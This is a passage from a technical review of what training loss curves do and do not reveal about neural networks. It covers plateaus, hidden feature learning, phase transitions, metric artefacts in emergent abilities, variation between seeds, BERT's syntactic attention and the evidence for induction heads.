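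To test whether models use these features, Naidu and colleagues ablated them by shifting the activations along the probe's direction just far enough to reach the probe's decision boundary. As a control, they removed a random direction instead.

| Task and feature | Loss of intact model | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
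| 32-bit addition, carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition, first operand | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition, first operand | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64-bit addition, first operand | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0032 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit multiplication, first operand | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

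The results for the carry are consistent and support the claim that the models use it, but the results for the first operand are inconsistent. Removing the operand's bit ruined 32-bit addition but had no effect on 16-bit addition or multiplication. The 16-bit models may store the bit in more than one place, or they may not use the copy that the probe found. The 32-bit model's loss of 0.79 nats is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each bit even odds. The ablation must therefore have made the model confidently wrong, which removing one piece of information would not do by itself.

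The timing of the ablations is a bigger problem for the causal interpretation. The addition models had already passed the drop, since their loss was near 10⁻¹⁰, so the ablations show only what the finished models depend on. To show that a feature formed during the plateau caused the drop, researchers would have to prevent it from forming and see whether the drop is delayed.

The probes also had only one control, an identical network with random weights. Comparing against it shows that training made the features easier to read, but not that the model computes them. A carry depends on whether a weighted sum of the earlier bits passes a threshold, which a linear probe can compute itself. So the probe could have computed the carry even if the model had only moved the earlier bits to the right position.

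For many quiet features, the probes' errors fell as the training budget grew, then rose again after the transition. Each budget was a separate run, so this shows that networks trained for longer lacked the feature in a readable form, not that any one network lost it. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these networks may use other representations, but did not investigate this. Such a feature could have been a temporary aid to learning or a by-product that never mattered, and ablating the finished model can't show which.

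### When gradient descent really slows down

Some plateaus occur because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if the weights moved far enough in the right direction. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it slows down nearby. The origin was a saddle point in the parity example, where each weight's growth rate was v³.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of these plateaus for two-layer networks that start with very small weights and minimise squared error. At first all the neurons are dormant: their weights are too small to affect the output. Each one turns towards a direction that would reduce the remaining error. Eventually one grows large enough to affect the output, the active neurons adjust together, and the loss drops. The error that remains then determines which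 way the dormant neurons turn, and the cycle repeats. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses the same account to explain staircase-shaped loss curves.

The neurons learn during the plateau because they turn faster than they grow. For a neuron of size s, the speeds are proportional to

turning: s^(κ−2)  growth: s^(κ−1)

where κ depends on the type of neuron. It is 2 for an ordinary ReLU neuron and 3 for one that squares its input. In either case, a neuron of size 0.01 turns about 100 times as fast as it grows. It can therefore point in nearly the right direction before it has any noticeable effect on the loss.

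The length of the plateau depends on the size of the starting weights. For a neuron that has already found its direction, starting at a size of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the wait if κ is 2 and multiplies it by about 100 if κ is 3. A long plateau may therefore reflect small starting weights more than a difficult feature. The theory's predictions of the order, timing and size of the drops matched experiments on several kinds of network. Kunin and colleagues proved that the theory becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero, but their proof covers only a simple linear network.

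During a plateau, the network's predictions and the size of its neurons change slowly, but the direction of its neurons may change faster. Two networks near the same saddle point can have the same loss even if one has yet to find a useful direction and the other is about to improve. A flat loss is evidence for stagnation over hidden progress only if stagnant networks plateau more often than networks that are about to improve.

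These experiments can't show how often each occurs, because the researchers mostly chose tasks their networks eventually learned. Naidu and colleagues, for example, made sure at least one model per task reached 100% accuracy. A developer watching a flat curve doesn't know whether a drop will follow, so the plateau is weak evidence either way.

### A proof that features can come first

Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, proved that a network can learn all the relevant directions of its input while the loss stays almost constant. The target depends on r directions in a much higher-dimensional space. To see which directions the network relies on, Kumar calculates how small changes in the input affect its output and combines the results over all inputs. The r most important directions form a subspace that can be compared with the one the target depends on.

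By the theorem, with high probability, the match between the two on the worst direction rises from at most 0.25 to at least 0.75 during the plateau, on a scale from 0 to 1. The features also become more useful. A new output layer fitted to the starting features would leave almost all the squared error, while one fitted during the plateau leaves about 60%. This new layer is never added to the network. Later in the same run, the network's own loss falls below its lowest value during the plateau.

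The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, and its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.
- Every update uses the exact average gradient over that distribution, as if the training data were infinite.
- The starting weights and the steps are very small, and the network and input space are large enough to meet a long list of conditions.
- The target is a sum of damped cubic functions, one for each relevant direction and all of similar strength, with at most a small extra term.

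Kumar gives no practical estimate of how wide the network has to be. The pattern was similar in experiments outside these conditions. With a target that multiplied two inputs after passing one through a smooth gate, the average match rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in the first 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its starting value.

A related theorem covers networks with SwiGLU layers, a gated design common in language models. It applies to a much wider class of targets, but guarantees only that the network's most important direction lies close to the relevant subspace. It also assumes exact gradients, Gaussian inputs, vanishingly small starting weights and an output whose constant term is always fitted exactly. Kumar has not proved that the loss of such a network later falls.

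### Optimizers that keep moving

Small gradients slow ordinary gradient descent, but some optimizers take steps of the same length no matter how small the gradient is. Muon, one of the six optimizers that Zhang and colleagues compared, approximates one such method, the polar update. This update keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but gives them all equal strength.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) shows how steps of fixed length can produce a plateau. Suppose one weight is too high by 0.15 and every step has length 0.3. The weight then alternates between 0.15 too low and 0.15 too high, so the loss from it never changes. Errors in other directions can meanwhile shrink, and if they contribute little to the loss, the curve stays almost flat. On the same problems, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches zero loss, so the plateau comes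 from the optimizer.

When the other errors are already zero, the weights return to the same values every two steps. They move as fast as before, but the network learns nothing. Comparing consecutive checkpoints would therefore suggest constant change, even though checkpoints two steps apart are identical.

Kumar also proved that polar updates can find exactly the right subspace during a plateau. The loss stays within 1% of its starting value until after the features have formed, then falls by at least 3% of the target's variance. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, exact gradients and an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. The target must be a sum of at least two ReLU neurons pointing in perpendicular directions. The input must have at least 64 times as many dimensions as relevant directions, and at least 400 irrelevant directions. The initial hidden weights must be large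 compared with the step size. Training keeps the output weights fixed at very small values and refits a constant term at every step.

The loss doesn't respond because the output weights are small, so the hidden features can change a great deal without much effect on the output. In deeper networks, Kumar produced the effect by freezing every layer after the first. The average loss over two steps then stayed within 5% in almost all runs, while the worst-direction match rose by 0.38 to 0.53. Unfreezing the later layers let the loss fall.

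This is good evidence that the frozen layers kept the loss flat in those networks. But the experiments used exact polar updates on the full training set, without momentum. In the deep networks, Muon's usual approximation and the momentum settings that Kumar tried disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving features. So the results don't show that an ordinary Muon run is learning during a plateau.

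### Flat training loss in modular addition

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found networks that kept improving after fitting their training data. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo the prime 31, using 768 pairs for training and holding out 193. Before drawing the 20 runs, they fixed the window they would examine at steps 4,500 to 12,000.

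In every run, the network classified all the training pairs correctly throughout the window, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The share of variation in the hidden activations that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. A new output layer fitted to the features using only the training pairs reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 6,500. The network's own output layer did not reach that accuracy until step 9,631 or later.

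This can happen because the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. A network that gets all its training answers right can keep the same average confidence on them while its answers on other pairs change. The improvement was obvious in held-out accuracy but didn't appear in the training loss. This kind of hidden progress is less likely in a large language model, because its training loss and test loss are usually close.

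The flatness also depended on the settings. With one hidden layer, 9 of 10 runs met a similar set of criteria at p = 23, 4 of 10 did at p = 31, and none of the 10 runs at each of p = 47, 61 and 101 did. Networks with three to five hidden layers met them in at least 38 of 40 runs at p = 31, but none did after the researchers changed the prime to 23 or the width to 512 without retuning. When the researchers replaced the polar updates with ordinary normalised gradients, the networks still learned the rule, but the loss fell as they learned it.

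Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved two theorems about networks with one hidden layer, trained with polar updates for the hidden weights and fixed-length gradient steps for the output weights. Both theorems assume that training starts at or very close to weights the researchers constructed, and neither shows that training from random weights would reach them.

The first theorem applies to primes p of at least 101 and to a network trained on the pairs whose difference is a nonzero square modulo p. The network needs at least p(p² + 3)/2 neurons, or 515,302 when p is 101. Its training loss stays within 0.0201 nats of log p, which is the loss from giving every answer the same probability, yet it gets every training answer right by a narrow margin. Held-out accuracy rises from zero to one, and the share of activation variation that depends on the sum rises by more than 0.0998.

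In the second theorem, the network trains on a random subset of the pairs, four-fifths of them on average, and the loss can stay near any positive level, however low. The theorem holds for every prime p above some unspecified size and needs p²(p − 1)² neurons. After one update, a new output layer fitted to the training pairs is accurate on most held-out pairs, long before the network itself is.

### Mechanisms that take over

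In these two theorems, held-out accuracy rises even though the network starts with the neurons or features it needs. In the first construction, one group of neurons computes the right answers from the beginning, while a second group interferes only on held-out pairs. Weight decay shrinks the second group until the network's predictions on those pairs are correct. A third group has output weights of zero in the idealised run behind the proof, so its neurons can shrink without changing any prediction. As they shrink, the share of activation variation that depends on the sum rises, even though the neurons that compute the answer have not changed. In the second construction, the initial features can already represent every function of the two inputs.

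A rise in a feature's share can therefore mean that competing features have shrunk. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's measurements suggest a similar competition in one-layer transformers with p = 113 that were trained from random weights. They separated the network's output into periodic functions of the sum and kept the eight frequencies strongest on the training pairs. This filtered output reached 50% held-out accuracy about 700 steps before the full output did. They conclude that the filter removed memorised terms that had been masking a general rule the network had already learned.

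The filter shows that the rule was present before it controlled the answers. To find when it took control, researchers would have to remove the memorised part and the periodic part separately at successive checkpoints, and see when removing the periodic part starts to do more harm than removing the memorised part. The training loss of these transformers stayed flat or rose only because the researchers let the overall scale of the output shrink slowly. Without that adjustment, the training loss fell by 7% to 10% while held-out accuracy rose.

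## When a sudden drop marks a new mechanism

A sharp drop in the loss on a fixed test set shows that the network's predictions on some examples improved just as sharply, but not that a new circuit formed at that moment. The circuit's parts may have been growing for a long time. In the parity example, the weights tripled before the loss changed. Some apparent jumps come from how researchers measured or plotted their results.

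### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Researchers often call a sudden drop in loss a phase transition, but the term has at least three meanings, and a single training curve can show only the loosest one.

In physics, a phase transition is a singularity, such as a point at which the magnetisation of a material jumps. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains why no finite system can have one. Physicists calculate quantities such as magnetisation from a sum of exponentials, one for each possible arrangement of the particles, and a finite sum of exponentials is always smooth. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same argument for any system with a finite number of variables that each take a finite number of values. The point was once so contentious that the chairman of a 1937 meeting held a vote on whether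 the theory could explain a sharp transition.

A finite system can still change steeply. Suppose a magnet has N spins that must all point the same way as each other. In a magnetic field h, in suitable units, its average magnetisation per spin is tanh(Nh). In a field of 0.01, this is 0.01 for one spin, 0.76 for 100 spins and almost 1 for 10,000. As N grows, the magnetisation switches from negative to positive over a narrower range of fields, but the switch becomes a true jump only as N goes to infinity. To argue that a drop in loss is a phase transition in this sense, researchers would have to train larger and larger networks and show that the drop keeps getting narrower.

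In Bayesian learning theory, a phase transition occurs when a different region of weights becomes the most probable as the amount of data changes. With few examples, most of the probability can lie on simple networks with a fairly high loss. As the number of examples grows, it can shift to more complex networks with a lower loss, at a point that depends on the trade-off between complexity and loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found such shifts in small networks that represent six features in two dimensions. Ordinary training of the same networks also produced plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. The researchers hypothesize that a Bayesian transition lies behind each drop. A training curve can't confirm this, because it tracks one set of weights during training and doesn't show how the probability of different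 weights changes with the amount of data.

In common usage, a phase transition is any fast change on a plot. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how BERT learns grammar, use the term interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence". To date a break in a score f, they find the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ steps. Like the rule that Kangaslahti and colleagues used to date breakthroughs, it doesn't show that the change was sudden.

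### Drops that don't need a new circuit

At least six things can make a curve drop or jump without a new circuit, and researchers can test for each:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| A metric with a threshold, such as accuracy | Score the same outputs with a continuous measure |
| A logarithmic axis | Plot the same numbers on a linear axis |
| A change in the learning rate | Fork the run before the change and keep the rate constant in one copy |
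| Unstable optimization | Look for a spike just before the drop, and repeat the run with other seeds or a lower learning rate |
| Widely spaced checkpoints | Rerun the interval and save checkpoints more often |
| A change in the data | Test every checkpoint on the same examples, and repeat the run with the training data in another order |

Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis can make a steady fall in loss look sudden. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 4 to 2 nats over 100,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the first 10,000 steps take up four-fifths of the width but contain only a tenth of the fall, so the curve looks like a long plateau with a sharp drop at the end.

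When training is unstable, the loss can spike and then drop as it recovers. The drop may be very fast, even though the network is only relearning what it had learned before the spike. A drop after a change in the training data is different, because a network that starts to receive computer code halfway through training may learn something new. Repeating the run with the data in another order shows whether the timing of the drop came from the data or from the network.

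Chen and colleagues checked several of these explanations for a drop in BERT's loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The learning rate stopped rising at step 10,000 and then declined steadily, so no abrupt change in the schedule coincided with the drop. They also plotted the loss against three measures other than training steps: the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. If the drop was sudden only because the optimizer moved faster for a while, it should have looked more gradual when plotted against path length, but it remained sharp.

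Other checks were less conclusive. A public set of BERT runs was consistent with the same explanation, but its checkpoints were too far apart to show when the change happened. The researchers' own runs often became unstable later in training, and restarting them produced artificial transitions, so they analyzed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps. They acknowledge that better settings might make even the early transition disappear.

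### When accuracy jumps and probability doesn't

The best-known dispute about artefacts concerns metrics with a threshold. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of 30 tokens, and gets each token right independently with probability p. Its exact-match score, the share of answers with no errors, is p³⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token, in nats | Exact match on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.00002 |
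| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.74 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the exact-match score from 0.04 to 0.74, but it lowers the loss by less than 0.1 nats, assuming the model gives the right token a probability equal to its accuracy. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 would almost certainly score zero on a 1,000-question test, so it would appear to have no ability at all.

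The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) replied that many of the jumps in ability came from the choice of metric.

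They tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with model size. When they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. The formula isn't exact because errors on different tokens are not independent.

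Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable. This fits their explanation, but it would be more persuasive if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. They also produced artificial jumps in the measured performance of image networks by choosing a metric with a threshold.

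The argument gives strong reason not to infer a mechanism from a jump in accuracy alone. It doesn't rule out that one formed, since a smooth average can hide sudden changes. The disputed curves also compared separate networks rather than one network at different points in training.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some jumps remain under other metrics, including jumps in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation between French and English. It also questions the rule for deciding which BIG-Bench results count as emergent. That rule is demanding because it requires the total range of a model family's scores to be about 100 times the typical difference between one model size and the next.

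Du and colleagues point out that the Brier score, a continuous metric, can improve without a model getting any better at finding the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in the LaMDA models disappeared under this score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.25. If it puts the other 0.75 on a single wrong option, its Brier score is 1.125. If it spreads the 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options, the score is 0.75. Du and colleagues' models stayed at chance on some tasks until the training loss reached about 2.2 nats. Before that threshold, the Brier score improved while the probability of the right answer stayed at the level of guessing.

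*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues for a genuine reorganisation because several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A single metric is therefore unlikely to have created the change. The simultaneous changes are weaker evidence of a new mechanism, since a disturbance in training could also move every measure at once. By 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

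### Variation between seeds

Jumps between model sizes can also be due to luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that most plots of ability against size include only one run per size. If some runs learn a task and others don't, the curve can jump because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. For example, suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the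 average score rises only from 39% to 56%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the metric's threshold had not created them. One change with size was genuinely abrupt. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers when the researchers varied depth, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer when they varied heads. Most runs still failed at those minimum sizes, so someone with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

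Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained 80 such copies further. A tenth of the training data came from the multiple-choice test MMLU. One group of copies scored near zero on MMLU because they didn't produce a valid answer, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. The copies' MMLU losses also formed separate groups, but their overall training losses formed a single smooth peak, so nobody could have told from the training loss alone which copies had learned the format.

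*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that seeds also affect when an ability appears within a run. The study used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to repeat a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training.

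The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. To see what had changed, the researchers ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced some heads' attention patterns with those from the later one. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier network could already use the information once attention supplied it.

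This is much better evidence about the mechanism than the jump itself. But the main tests used a single prompt for each task, and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt. Pythia's widely spaced checkpoints may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. The experiment doesn't explain why the attention patterns formed when they did.

Baherwani and colleagues matched drops in the loss curve to specific changes inside a network trained on an artificial task. A one-layer transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three particular input bits. The overall loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned one output bit. During one step, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the three bits needed for that output. When the researchers biased attention towards the right bits from the start, the network learned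 the whole task almost at once. They could interpret the drops this precisely because they had written the rule themselves and recorded the loss separately for each bit.

### How BERT learns syntax

Chen and colleagues tested the link between a drop in loss and an internal structure by interfering with that structure while training BERT on ordinary text. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a passage. Earlier work had found that some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, to predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". The researchers call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

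To measure it, they found the head that best tracks each grammatical relation, then counted how often that head's strongest attention linked a word to the word it modifies or depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

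In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, syntactic attention rose sharply and then levelled off. The grammar score began to improve a little later, while the loss was still falling. Both changes were still clear in continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. The single drop in the loss curve therefore contained at least two events, one inside the model and a later one in its behaviour.

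The order suggests that the attention structure helps BERT learn grammar, but something else could have caused both. Among 25 finished BERT models, those with more syntactic attention did not have lower losses or better grammar scores. But all 25 had already formed the structure, and having more of it may not help once there is enough.

To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises:

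L = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

For each pair of related words, the added term counts the strongest attention that any head gives to the link between them. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers trained three models with each setting and compared their average results after 100,000 and 300,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar score, 100,000 steps | Prediction loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar score, 300,000 steps |
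|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure removed the sharp rises in syntactic attention and grammatical ability, and the loss fell earlier and more gradually instead of dropping steeply. Promoting the structure lowered the loss sooner but left the models much worse at prediction later, with no clear gain in grammar. The suppressed models had lower losses than the promoted ones but worse grammar, so ranking the two groups by loss would have given the wrong order for grammatical ability.

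This is direct evidence for the sixth and strongest claim on the earlier list, that a particular mechanism caused a change in the loss. The researchers prevented the structure from forming, and the drop that normally accompanied it did not occur. When they changed when the structure formed, the improvement in grammar still came after it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but models in which it was suppressed still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned some grammar in another way. The structure is also a pattern across many heads, not a full circuit, and the experiment doesn't show how the model uses attention to related words to judge grammar.

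The penalty may also have affected more than syntax, because grammatically related words are often close together, and penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty might have changed some closely related factor. A useful control would be to penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words that are equally far apart. If that also removed the drop, syntax would be a poor explanation for it.

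### A competing strategy

When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, well before the usual drop. For a while, the suppressed models predicted better than both the ordinary models and the promoted ones. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT has another way to lower the loss, which syntactic attention normally holds back.

They suggest that this strategy uses the meaning of words across a whole passage instead of local grammar. To test this, they hid one word in passages of different lengths. The suppressed models improved first on the longest passages and later on shorter ones. Their attention heads also concentrated on a few words that were not necessarily nearby. This attention pattern is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that attention is an unreliable guide to which words matter for a prediction.

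The timing of the suppression is better evidence that the two strategies compete. When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention formed sooner than usual and rose further. When they kept the penalty well past step 6,000, the later rise became weaker and eventually disappeared. The models did worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was taking hold. If the penalty had only delayed syntactic attention, it should have formed normally whenever the penalty ended.

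The most effective early suppression gave only a temporary advantage. By step 300,000, those models had the same average loss as the ordinary ones, although their predictions differed from those of ordinary models more than ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other. The ordinary loss curve did not reveal that a second strategy was available, and the researchers saw it only after they had blocked the first.

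### Mechanisms that form without a visible drop

A mechanism may form without a visible drop in the loss, either because the network cannot use it yet or because it affects too few tokens to move the average. In the suppressed BERT models, for example, Chen and colleagues found that the ability to predict words from stretches of text improved in quick steps, one for each length of stretch, while the loss on ordinary held-out text declined smoothly.

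A loss curve without a sudden drop can still rule out a claim about a particular circuit if researchers say in advance how many tokens the circuit should affect, by how much, and how quickly. For example, a circuit that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 5% of tokens within 1,000 steps should lower the mean loss by 0.05 nats over those steps, unless the model gets worse on other tokens at the same time.

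## Induction heads: from coincidence in time to cause

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made the best-known inference from a loss curve to a circuit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They argued that a small bump in the curve early in the training of language models marks the formation of induction heads, and that these heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, which is the use of earlier tokens in a text to better predict later ones. They could tell from the loss curve when something changed, but they had to look inside the models and alter them to connect the change to a circuit.

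### How the circuit works

Suppose a text contains the words "Ada Lovelace met Ada", and each word is one token. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position, and attends most where the two match. The circuit uses two heads to predict "Lovelace":

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" now also holds the information that "Ada" came before it.
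2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that came just after an earlier "Ada". It attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there to the output, which raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head has to choose "Lovelace" based on the token before it, and in an ordinary one-layer model the key at "Lovelace" contains no information about "Ada".

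The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated once, where memorised word pairs don't help. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and makes that token more probable. Its prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that token.

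This definition describes what a head does, not how it does it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second design, in which the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then attends one position later. Correctly inferring that induction heads have formed would therefore not show which of these circuits a model uses.

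### The argument from timing

Olsson and colleagues compared saved copies of 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

Their argument has four premises:

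- In models with more than one layer, the loss curve has a bump at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, where the loss falls faster than just before or after.
- In the same window, the in-context learning score rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stays there.
- Induction heads form in the same window.
- One-layer models have no bump, never form induction heads and gain little in-context learning.

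The window is approximate. For the small models, the description of the training setup puts it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

Unlike most new abilities, this one affects enough tokens to show up in the average loss. The models process up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so 94% of positions come after the 500th. If the loss at those positions falls by a further 0.25 nats, the average falls by almost as much.

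Losses on individual tokens support the explanation more strongly than timing alone. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at predicting "Dursleys" after earlier appearances of the name. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies whatever followed a token last time would make this mistake, and a general improvement in prediction would not explain it. Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage as an illustration.

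### Other explanations for the coincidence

Bumps in a training curve can come from the data or from planned changes in the training settings. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same tokens in the same order. An unusual stretch of text could therefore have affected all of them at once. In the small models, the learning rate also rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens and stopped rising inside the window of 1 to 3 billion.

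The one-layer models are a good control for both possibilities, because the small models of every depth shared a data order and a schedule. The one-layer models had no bump, so neither the text nor the schedule can be the whole explanation. The small models also went through the same change when the researchers trained them on a different dataset, made up only of books.

The large models provide weaker evidence about timing. The researchers saved a copy of each small model every 50 steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens, but saved the large models only when the number of steps had doubled, which gave about 15 copies of each. For the four smaller models in the large group, only one copy falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion, so two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

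A shared cause is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers. That general ability could produce induction heads and, separately, other mechanisms for using context. One-layer models would still lack the ability and everything it produces, so the control can't rule out this explanation.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" warns that a constant in-context learning score after the bump doesn't imply a constant mechanism. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so keeping its loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower becomes harder and may require new mechanisms. The argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning is therefore stronger just after the bump than at the end of training.

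### Changing the keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. They replaced the key at each position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this "smeared key", the position of "Lovelace" carries information about "Ada" without needing an earlier layer, so a single layer can perform induction.

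One-layer models can't combine heads from different layers, and ordinary ones never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. One-layer models with smeared keys, which include the previous token, did show it. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed it earlier than usual. In the smallest models, these results count against the idea that a shared cause produced both the induction heads and the improvement.

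The change isn't specific to induction heads, though, because any computation that uses the previous token would benefit from it. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger models. They trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues also ablated attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the bump to the end of training. They consider this their strongest evidence.

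Removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. But the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and it can rise because the model has become worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more room for the context to help.

Ablation is harder to interpret in models that also have feed-forward layers, because in-context learning can come from interactions between those layers and attention. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations at all. They rate their evidence as follows:

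| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examines individual heads in large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another sorted invented phrases such as "blue pear" by pattern, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right kind. These heads make it plausible that the same circuit supports more abstract abilities, but a few examples can't show how much of in-context learning depends on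 such heads.

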